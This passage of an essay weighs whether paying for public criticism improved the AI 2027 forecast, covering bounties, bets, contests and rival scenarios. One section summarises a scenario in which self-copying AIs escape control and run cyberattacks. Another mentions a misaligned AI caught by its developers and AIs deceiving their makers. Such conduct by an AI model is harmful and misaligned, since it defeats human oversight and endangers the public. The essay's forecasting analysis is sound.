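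The assumption of independence doesn't fit Yitz's story very well. In the story, the trade war leads to the crash and also cuts America off from Taiwanese chips, which gives American politicians less reason to defend the island. Suppose a crash raises the chance of war and the chance of unrest to 50% each, while the overall chance of each stays at 30%. All three shocks then happen together 7.5% of the time, almost three times as often as before. The chance of at least one shock falls, but only to about 57%, so the median must still include a delay.

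### The Rogue Replication Timeline

Ånestrand's scenario follows AI 2027 until mid-2026. Then someone releases an AI that anyone can download and that can copy itself onto computers it rents. Some people set it loose carelessly and others on purpose. By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running outside anyone's control. Around 70% are trying to make money, 20% are waging cyberwarfare and 3% have destructive goals. Governments can't get rid of them all without shutting down most data centres.

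The number rises to about a million in early 2027, after the American government uses OpenBrain's Agent-2 for cyberattacks and some copies leak. In AI 2027, the most dangerous systems stay inside a few companies and governments. Ånestrand thinks such systems would escape, and that constant trouble from them would push the United States and China to cooperate earlier. Ånestrand's story ends with the two powers sharing control of the world under a treaty, whereas in AI 2027 America prevails.

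Ånestrand backed this up with separate forecasts of when the first wave would start and how many rogue AIs there could be. Some of the numbers can be compared directly with those in AI 2027. For example, 8% of Americans consider AI the country's most important problem in Ånestrand's April 2027, compared with 5% in the original. When a reader thought the story underestimated AIs that recruit human followers, Ånestrand drew on the forecasts to reply that Agent-2 needs too much computing power for there ever to be more than a few million rogue copies.

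### What is known about the results

Kokotajlo's assessment of Yitz's story is the only published judgement of an entry that could be found. In spring 2025, he wrote that very few people had taken up the offer and that Yitz's scenario was the frontrunner for overall quality. He said it still didn't meet the bar, mainly because it ended too soon. He wanted it to continue through 2028 and 2029 and include Yitz's best guess of when artificial general intelligence would arrive and how the story would end for humanity.

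The criticism is fair for a story that stops with the chip factories still in ruins. But the published offer had no such requirement, and meeting one takes more work for people who expect slow progress, because they have more years to cover. *A Medium Scenario* continues to 2035 and Slopworld ends with a nuclear war, so neither obviously has this problem. No decision on either could be found.

No list of winners, number of entries or record of a $2,500 payment could be found. When AI 2027's authors confirmed in December 2025 that they had run a contest, they praised Slopworld and encouraged people to read it, but the only payment to titotal they mentioned was the $500 for the critique of the timelines model. In September 2026 AI 2027's introduction still described the prizes as something the AI Futures Project planned to give out. That wording may just be out of date, and the project may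 have paid people without announcing it, so the missing records don't show that nobody won.

### Do critics owe a scenario of their own?

Kokotajlo has also asked critics outside the contest to write scenarios, which led to an argument on LessWrong, the forum where Yitz's story appeared. One commenter disliked the trend of asking people who wanted to criticise one aspect of AI 2027 to write a complete scenario. The commenter argued that these critics could give detailed and useful criticism without predicting almost everything about AI and society, and that even small inconveniences discourage people.

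Kokotajlo's defender replied that most people talk about the future of AI in generalities and that detailed best guesses are rare. The defender thought that the person who has done the most work has the most right to ask others for a smaller effort, and compared AI 2027 to redecorating a shared room that everyone had neglected for years. The others could paint the rest of the room the way they liked instead of complaining. Somebody answered that if the decorator brings in plants that another person is allergic to, "you should have done it yourself" is a terrible reply.

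The allergy example seems right for criticisms of specific flaws. Johnson showed that half of the time-horizon method barely depended on its starting point, and a scenario about the 2030s would have added nothing. The case for asking critics for a scenario is stronger when they reject the whole forecast. "AI will hit a limit" is hard to argue with until its proponent says where the limit is and which jobs it protects, as Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues did.

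It is unclear whether such requests discourage criticism. The defender saw no evidence that they had, while another commenter pointed out that pressure could make some people write and others stay away. Writing a scenario can take a lot of work. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say that *AI 2040*, a scenario they present as a recommendation and not a prediction, took up most of their time for a year. The public offers were less demanding than the requests on LessWrong, since a critic could claim $100 for an error without proposing an alternative.

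## Does paying for public criticism make a scenario forecast better?

Paid public review means inviting anyone to criticise a published forecast and paying for the criticism that its authors accept. For this to be a good way of checking a forecast like AI 2027, four things need to be true:

1. Outsiders find problems that the reviewers invited before publication missed.
2. Money gets people to look for those problems and report them.
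3. Authors can judge criticism of their own work fairly.
4. It is good enough to correct a forecast after people have read it.

### Did outsiders find what invited reviewers missed?

AI 2027 had invited reviewers, but they barely looked at the part with the worst problems. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the review the most intense he had seen for any big writing project. When asked whether any reviewer had noticed that the timelines model hardly responded to its starting point, he didn't know.

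Lifland answered that nobody had raised titotal's criticisms. The authors had sent the timelines write-up to everyone who received the later drafts of the story, but he thought almost none of them looked at it. He had asked a few people, mainly FutureSearch's forecasters, to review the timelines specifically, but he asked for their estimates, not their views on the model's structure. The authors had put about 5% as much effort into the timelines model as into the story.

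So this wasn't a comparison between the public and experts who had gone through the code. One competent person, paid to test the simulation before publication, might have found the same bug. One clear advantage of public criticism was that the critics chose what to check. Lifland thought the story was much more valuable than the model, and was surprised that so much of the good criticism was about the model. A commenter suggested two reasons: the model probably had more mistakes because the authors had spent less time on it, and the early date was what made AI 2027 stand out.

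The story held up better against this kind of scrutiny. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, asked why the misaligned AI lets the company lock its shared memory when it could surely tell that the staff had caught it. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo agreed that this was a good objection, but he had already considered it and kept the plot. He thought the AI might be brilliant at research but poor at company politics, or the committee might have acted before the AI could respond.

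### Did the money draw out the criticism?

titotal gave a different motive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, quotes titotal as having been happy to dismiss the work and wait for its predictions to fail. But it kept spreading, and a YouTube video about it got millions of views.

The $500 also seems too small to explain the work. titotal reconstructed the model, wrote new code, fitted alternative curves and corresponded with the authors for weeks. The number of hours isn't known, but 100 hours would work out to $5 an hour, and titotal had no guarantee of being paid.

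People also report small mistakes without being paid. When Kokotajlo and colleagues launched AI 2040, a reader noticed a footnote that said world GDP would grow by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s. That would multiply GDP by a 1 followed by 200 zeros, and the authors evidently meant 200 times. AI 2027's error bounty covered this kind of mistake, but AI 2040's launch post offered no reward.

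Much larger prizes may not change this. The Future Fund (2022), a philanthropic organisation, offered up to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its assumptions about AI. The blogger Trevor Klee responded that people already enjoyed writing long posts about AI timelines, and that he would have written his for free or for a far smaller prize. He suggested instead paying 20 postdocs to work on the subject together for six months.

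The offers could still have helped by showing that the authors wanted to hear from critics. titotal thanked Lifland for "rewarding deep critique", and a critic who expects a serious reply has more reason to take trouble. But the response was thin for such a famous piece of work. In AXRP's *50*, the August 2026 podcast episode in which Filan interviewed him, Lifland said that he was disappointed by how little high-quality work had built on AI 2027. The alternative scenarios people submitted "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped". (They had recorded the conversation months earlier.)

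### Can authors judge criticism of their own work?

The AI Futures Project has a mixed record of responding to criticism. Lifland paid a critic whose critique called the model "bad" in its title, and he publicly conceded several points. But he set aside the section that exposed the most serious bug, partly because the model's output seemed reasonable to him. When another commenter wanted a prominent warning about how much of the forecast rested on judgment, he hesitated because some readers might then dismiss the forecast altogether. He admitted that this could be motivated reasoning and agreed to consider a warning, which the project later added.

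Two contests with far more money handled this problem differently. The Future Fund set numerical thresholds for changing its mind. To win one of its largest prizes, an entrant had to move the fund's probability of artificial general intelligence by January 2043 below 3% or above 75%. The fund also offered $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference on one of its questions, even if the fund's probabilities hardly moved, and $200,000 for the standard critique of its position.

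Thresholds make it harder for a sponsor to be vague about whether an argument has persuaded it. But the fund's staff would still have decided what their own probability was, and nobody could have proved them wrong if they settled on 4%. The fund therefore also planned a separate panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. It never got to test this design properly because FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it, went bankrupt in November 2022. As a result, we don't know whether such large prizes would have changed the fund's views.

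Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, ran a contest in 2023 to test its arguments about AI and find new considerations. It accepted work published since late September 2022, when the Future Fund announced its prizes, so people could enter essays they had written for that earlier contest. It paid six winners a total of $225,000, an average of $37,500 each, or 75 times titotal's award.

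Open Philanthropy considered using outside judges but decided against it. Jason Schukraft explained that the aim was to update the organisation's own thinking, and that an outsider would find it harder to represent its point of view. But he also expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's worldview, and worried that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone who argued in an unfamiliar style. Partly for that reason, Open Philanthropy was also working directly with people who disagreed with it about AI risk. There seems to be no public account of how far the winning essays changed its views.

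Schukraft's argument applies well to the AI Futures Project's change-of-mind payment, since only Kokotajlo can say whether he has changed his mind. It doesn't apply to the error bounty, because an outside programmer could have judged whether the code matched the equation Lifland intended, and could have heard an appeal from a critic whose report Lifland had set aside.

### Is correcting a forecast after publication good enough?

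titotal thought the timelines model had too little support from data or theory for anyone to promote it in the first place. titotal had seen people base life decisions on AI 2027, and wanted them to make plans that could cope with extreme uncertainty about AI.

Some readers objected more to the presentation. One LessWrong commenter gave weight to the authors' intuitions but considered them very different evidence from a straightforward extrapolation of a trend. The commenter argued that if the answer depends heavily on a few parameters chosen because they feel right, the authors "might as well draw the graph by hand". Another commenter had found that most people outside AI research were extremely surprised to learn that the models hadn't generated the story.

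Kokotajlo replied that the second complaint went too far. He said that the forecasts of computing power had gone directly into the story, and that early research on AI goals had largely determined the goals its AIs end up with. He added that if the timelines model had convinced the team that 2027 was implausible, they would have rewritten the story. Lifland thought the website's front page had been careful, but he accepted that the team had sometimes cited the length of the research as a reason to take the scenario seriously, and that people could read too much into this.

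Lifland defended publishing what he called the "least bad" model available. Publishing it showed readers where the dates came from, let people like titotal criticise them, and gave other forecasters something to improve. The first commenter answered that a forecast "isn't graded on a curve", so even the best one available may not be good enough. Lifland's argument seems right about publishing a flawed model, but it is less convincing as a defence of publicising the results so widely before anyone had checked the code.

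Zvi was more enthusiastic. He thought the way to get thoughtful criticism was to post a wrong answer at length, listen to the feedback and make the model less wrong. The economist Tyler Cowen had taken titotal's critique to vindicate his view that work on AI doom needs traditional peer review. Zvi replied that the critique was the peer review, and that it was working. He has a point, since a journal's referees might not have run the simulation backwards either. But he also thought that work has to attract readers to get this kind of review, which means the claims spread before they are carefully checked.

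Almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 site within a few weeks, before the main corrections, and 166,000 had watched one interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander. Anyone who never came back would have missed the later notes. Even readers who see a clarification can ignore it. Lifland told Filan that journalists attributed the forecasts on the new model's front page to Kokotajlo, although the graphs were labelled with Lifland's name.

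A writer on AI governance who admired titotal's critique and accepted its technical points offered a more practical defence, arguing that doing nothing is also a bet, usually on the unstated assumption that life will go on much as before. Most people are doing very little about AI, so the few who save less or put off having children for some years may be hedging sensibly. In policy work, there may be no plan that suits every possible arrival date for artificial general intelligence. Someone who expects it in a few years might try to join the current administration, while someone who expects it in 30 might spend a decade building expertise.

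This is a good argument for using rough forecasts when there is nothing better. It also makes corrections more important, because if the right career depends on the date, an error of more than two years could lead someone to choose the wrong one.

### What looking for errors can't check

A story can contain no identifiable error and still be wrong. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, argued that each successive passage was less likely to come true on time and had a less plausible cause. Suppose that a story has ten important steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have. Every step is a sensible guess, but the chance that all ten happen is

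0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

There is no mistake here for anyone to report.

The speed of progress after the superhuman coder is a real example. AI 2027 estimated that getting from there to full superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI speeding up the research, and predicted that it would take about a year with AI. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman objected that this would require nearly every part of the research to speed up by a similar amount. He was applying Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a job that don't get faster limit how fast the whole job can go. If AI made 99% of the work instantaneous, the other 1% would still take a year at its old pace, and if 5% stayed at the old pace, the work would take five years.

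The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote a reply, which the AI Futures Project endorsed. He argued that once AIs are better than the best human researchers at everything, no part of the job is too hard to automate. The limit would then be the computing power needed for experiments, so the question is how much more an AI could learn from the same amount of it. He thought much better judgment about which experiments to run could plausibly make that computing power over 100 times more useful.

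Nobody can settle this by finding an error in the code, and it may matter more than anything titotal found. Lifland himself considered the model of this later period more important than the timelines model and regretted that it had received much less attention.

### Bets and grades

Events can test the parts of a forecast that error-hunting can't. By spring 2025, the AI Futures Project had confirmed two bets:

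| | Diego Basch | Jan Kulveit |
|---|---|---|
| Critic's position | No superhuman coder by the end of 2028 | AI 2027 will prove less accurate than *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast |
| If the project wins | It gets $100 | It gets $800 |
| If the critic wins | Basch gets $100 | Kulveit gets $100 |
| Date | End of 2028 | April 2028 |
| Judge | Guillermo Rauch | Some of Zvi Mowshowitz, Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth and the three top AIs at the time |

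The project needs a 50% chance of winning to break even on Basch's bet. When Lifland made his original forecast, his overall median for a superhuman coder was 2030, so by his own estimate this was a poor bet.

On Kulveit's bet, the project risks $100 to win $800, so it breaks even if its chance of winning is 100/900, or about 11%. The team member who wrote up the bets thought Kokotajlo was "basically giving money away" at those odds. If the remark was serious, that team member thought AI 2027 had less than an 11% chance of matching the accuracy of Kokotajlo's earlier forecast.

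In these bets, authors don't judge their own critics, because both sides agreed on the terms and outside judges in advance. But the bets are slow to settle and cover very little of the scenario. Most of the bets people offered depended on whether AI would rapidly improve itself in 2027 or 2028, so AI 2027 asked instead for bets on what would happen if it did, which would test more of the scenario.

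Grading gives an answer sooner. The story's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, about 23 months after publication. At roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, which is what Lifland and Kokotajlo found when they graded their 2025 predictions, that would take

23 / 0.65 ≈ 35 months,

which means around March 2028. The AI Futures Project likewise concluded in April 2026 that an automated coder would arrive in 2028 if the pace continued. At the 75% that the authors estimated in July, the same calculation gives 31 months, or roughly the end of October 2027.

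After AI 2040's launch, Kokotajlo wrote that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than AI 2027 predicted and that AI had contributed more to economic growth. No full grading of the 2026 predictions could be found.

The authors did this grading themselves, although outsiders can check many of the figures. A bigger limitation is that 2025 was the least controversial part of the scenario. A forecaster could be right about that year's coding tools and revenue but wrong about whether AIs will deceive their developers in 2027.

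### Did AI 2040 repeat the offers?

The bets and bounties program doesn't appear to have been repeated. In the July 2026 launch post for AI 2040, Kokotajlo and colleagues promised to respond to critiques but didn't mention paying for them. The next day, in *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) asked for competing scenarios and other research, and said the team was considering "relatively significant monetary prizes" for useful follow-up work. There is no sign that the team has launched these prizes.

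The project did pay for criticism of AI 2040 in another way, by hiring a part-time consultant who spent much of the year before publication criticising the scenario and suggesting improvements. The authors acted on some of the suggestions and asked the consultant to publish the remaining objections alongside the launch. One objection was that readers couldn't tell which events the authors wanted and which they had included only for realism. For example, humanity hands control to AIs in 2040, but the scenario doesn't make clear whether the authors think that is the best outcome or just the best feasible one. The consultant warned readers that the payment meant the critique wasn't fully unbiased, but added that the project hadn't reviewed it.

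This arrangement has advantages over a bounty. The consultant could influence the work before publication, got paid without persuading the authors, and published the objections that remained unresolved. But the project had to choose its critic in advance, and it probably wouldn't have thought of Johnson or titotal.
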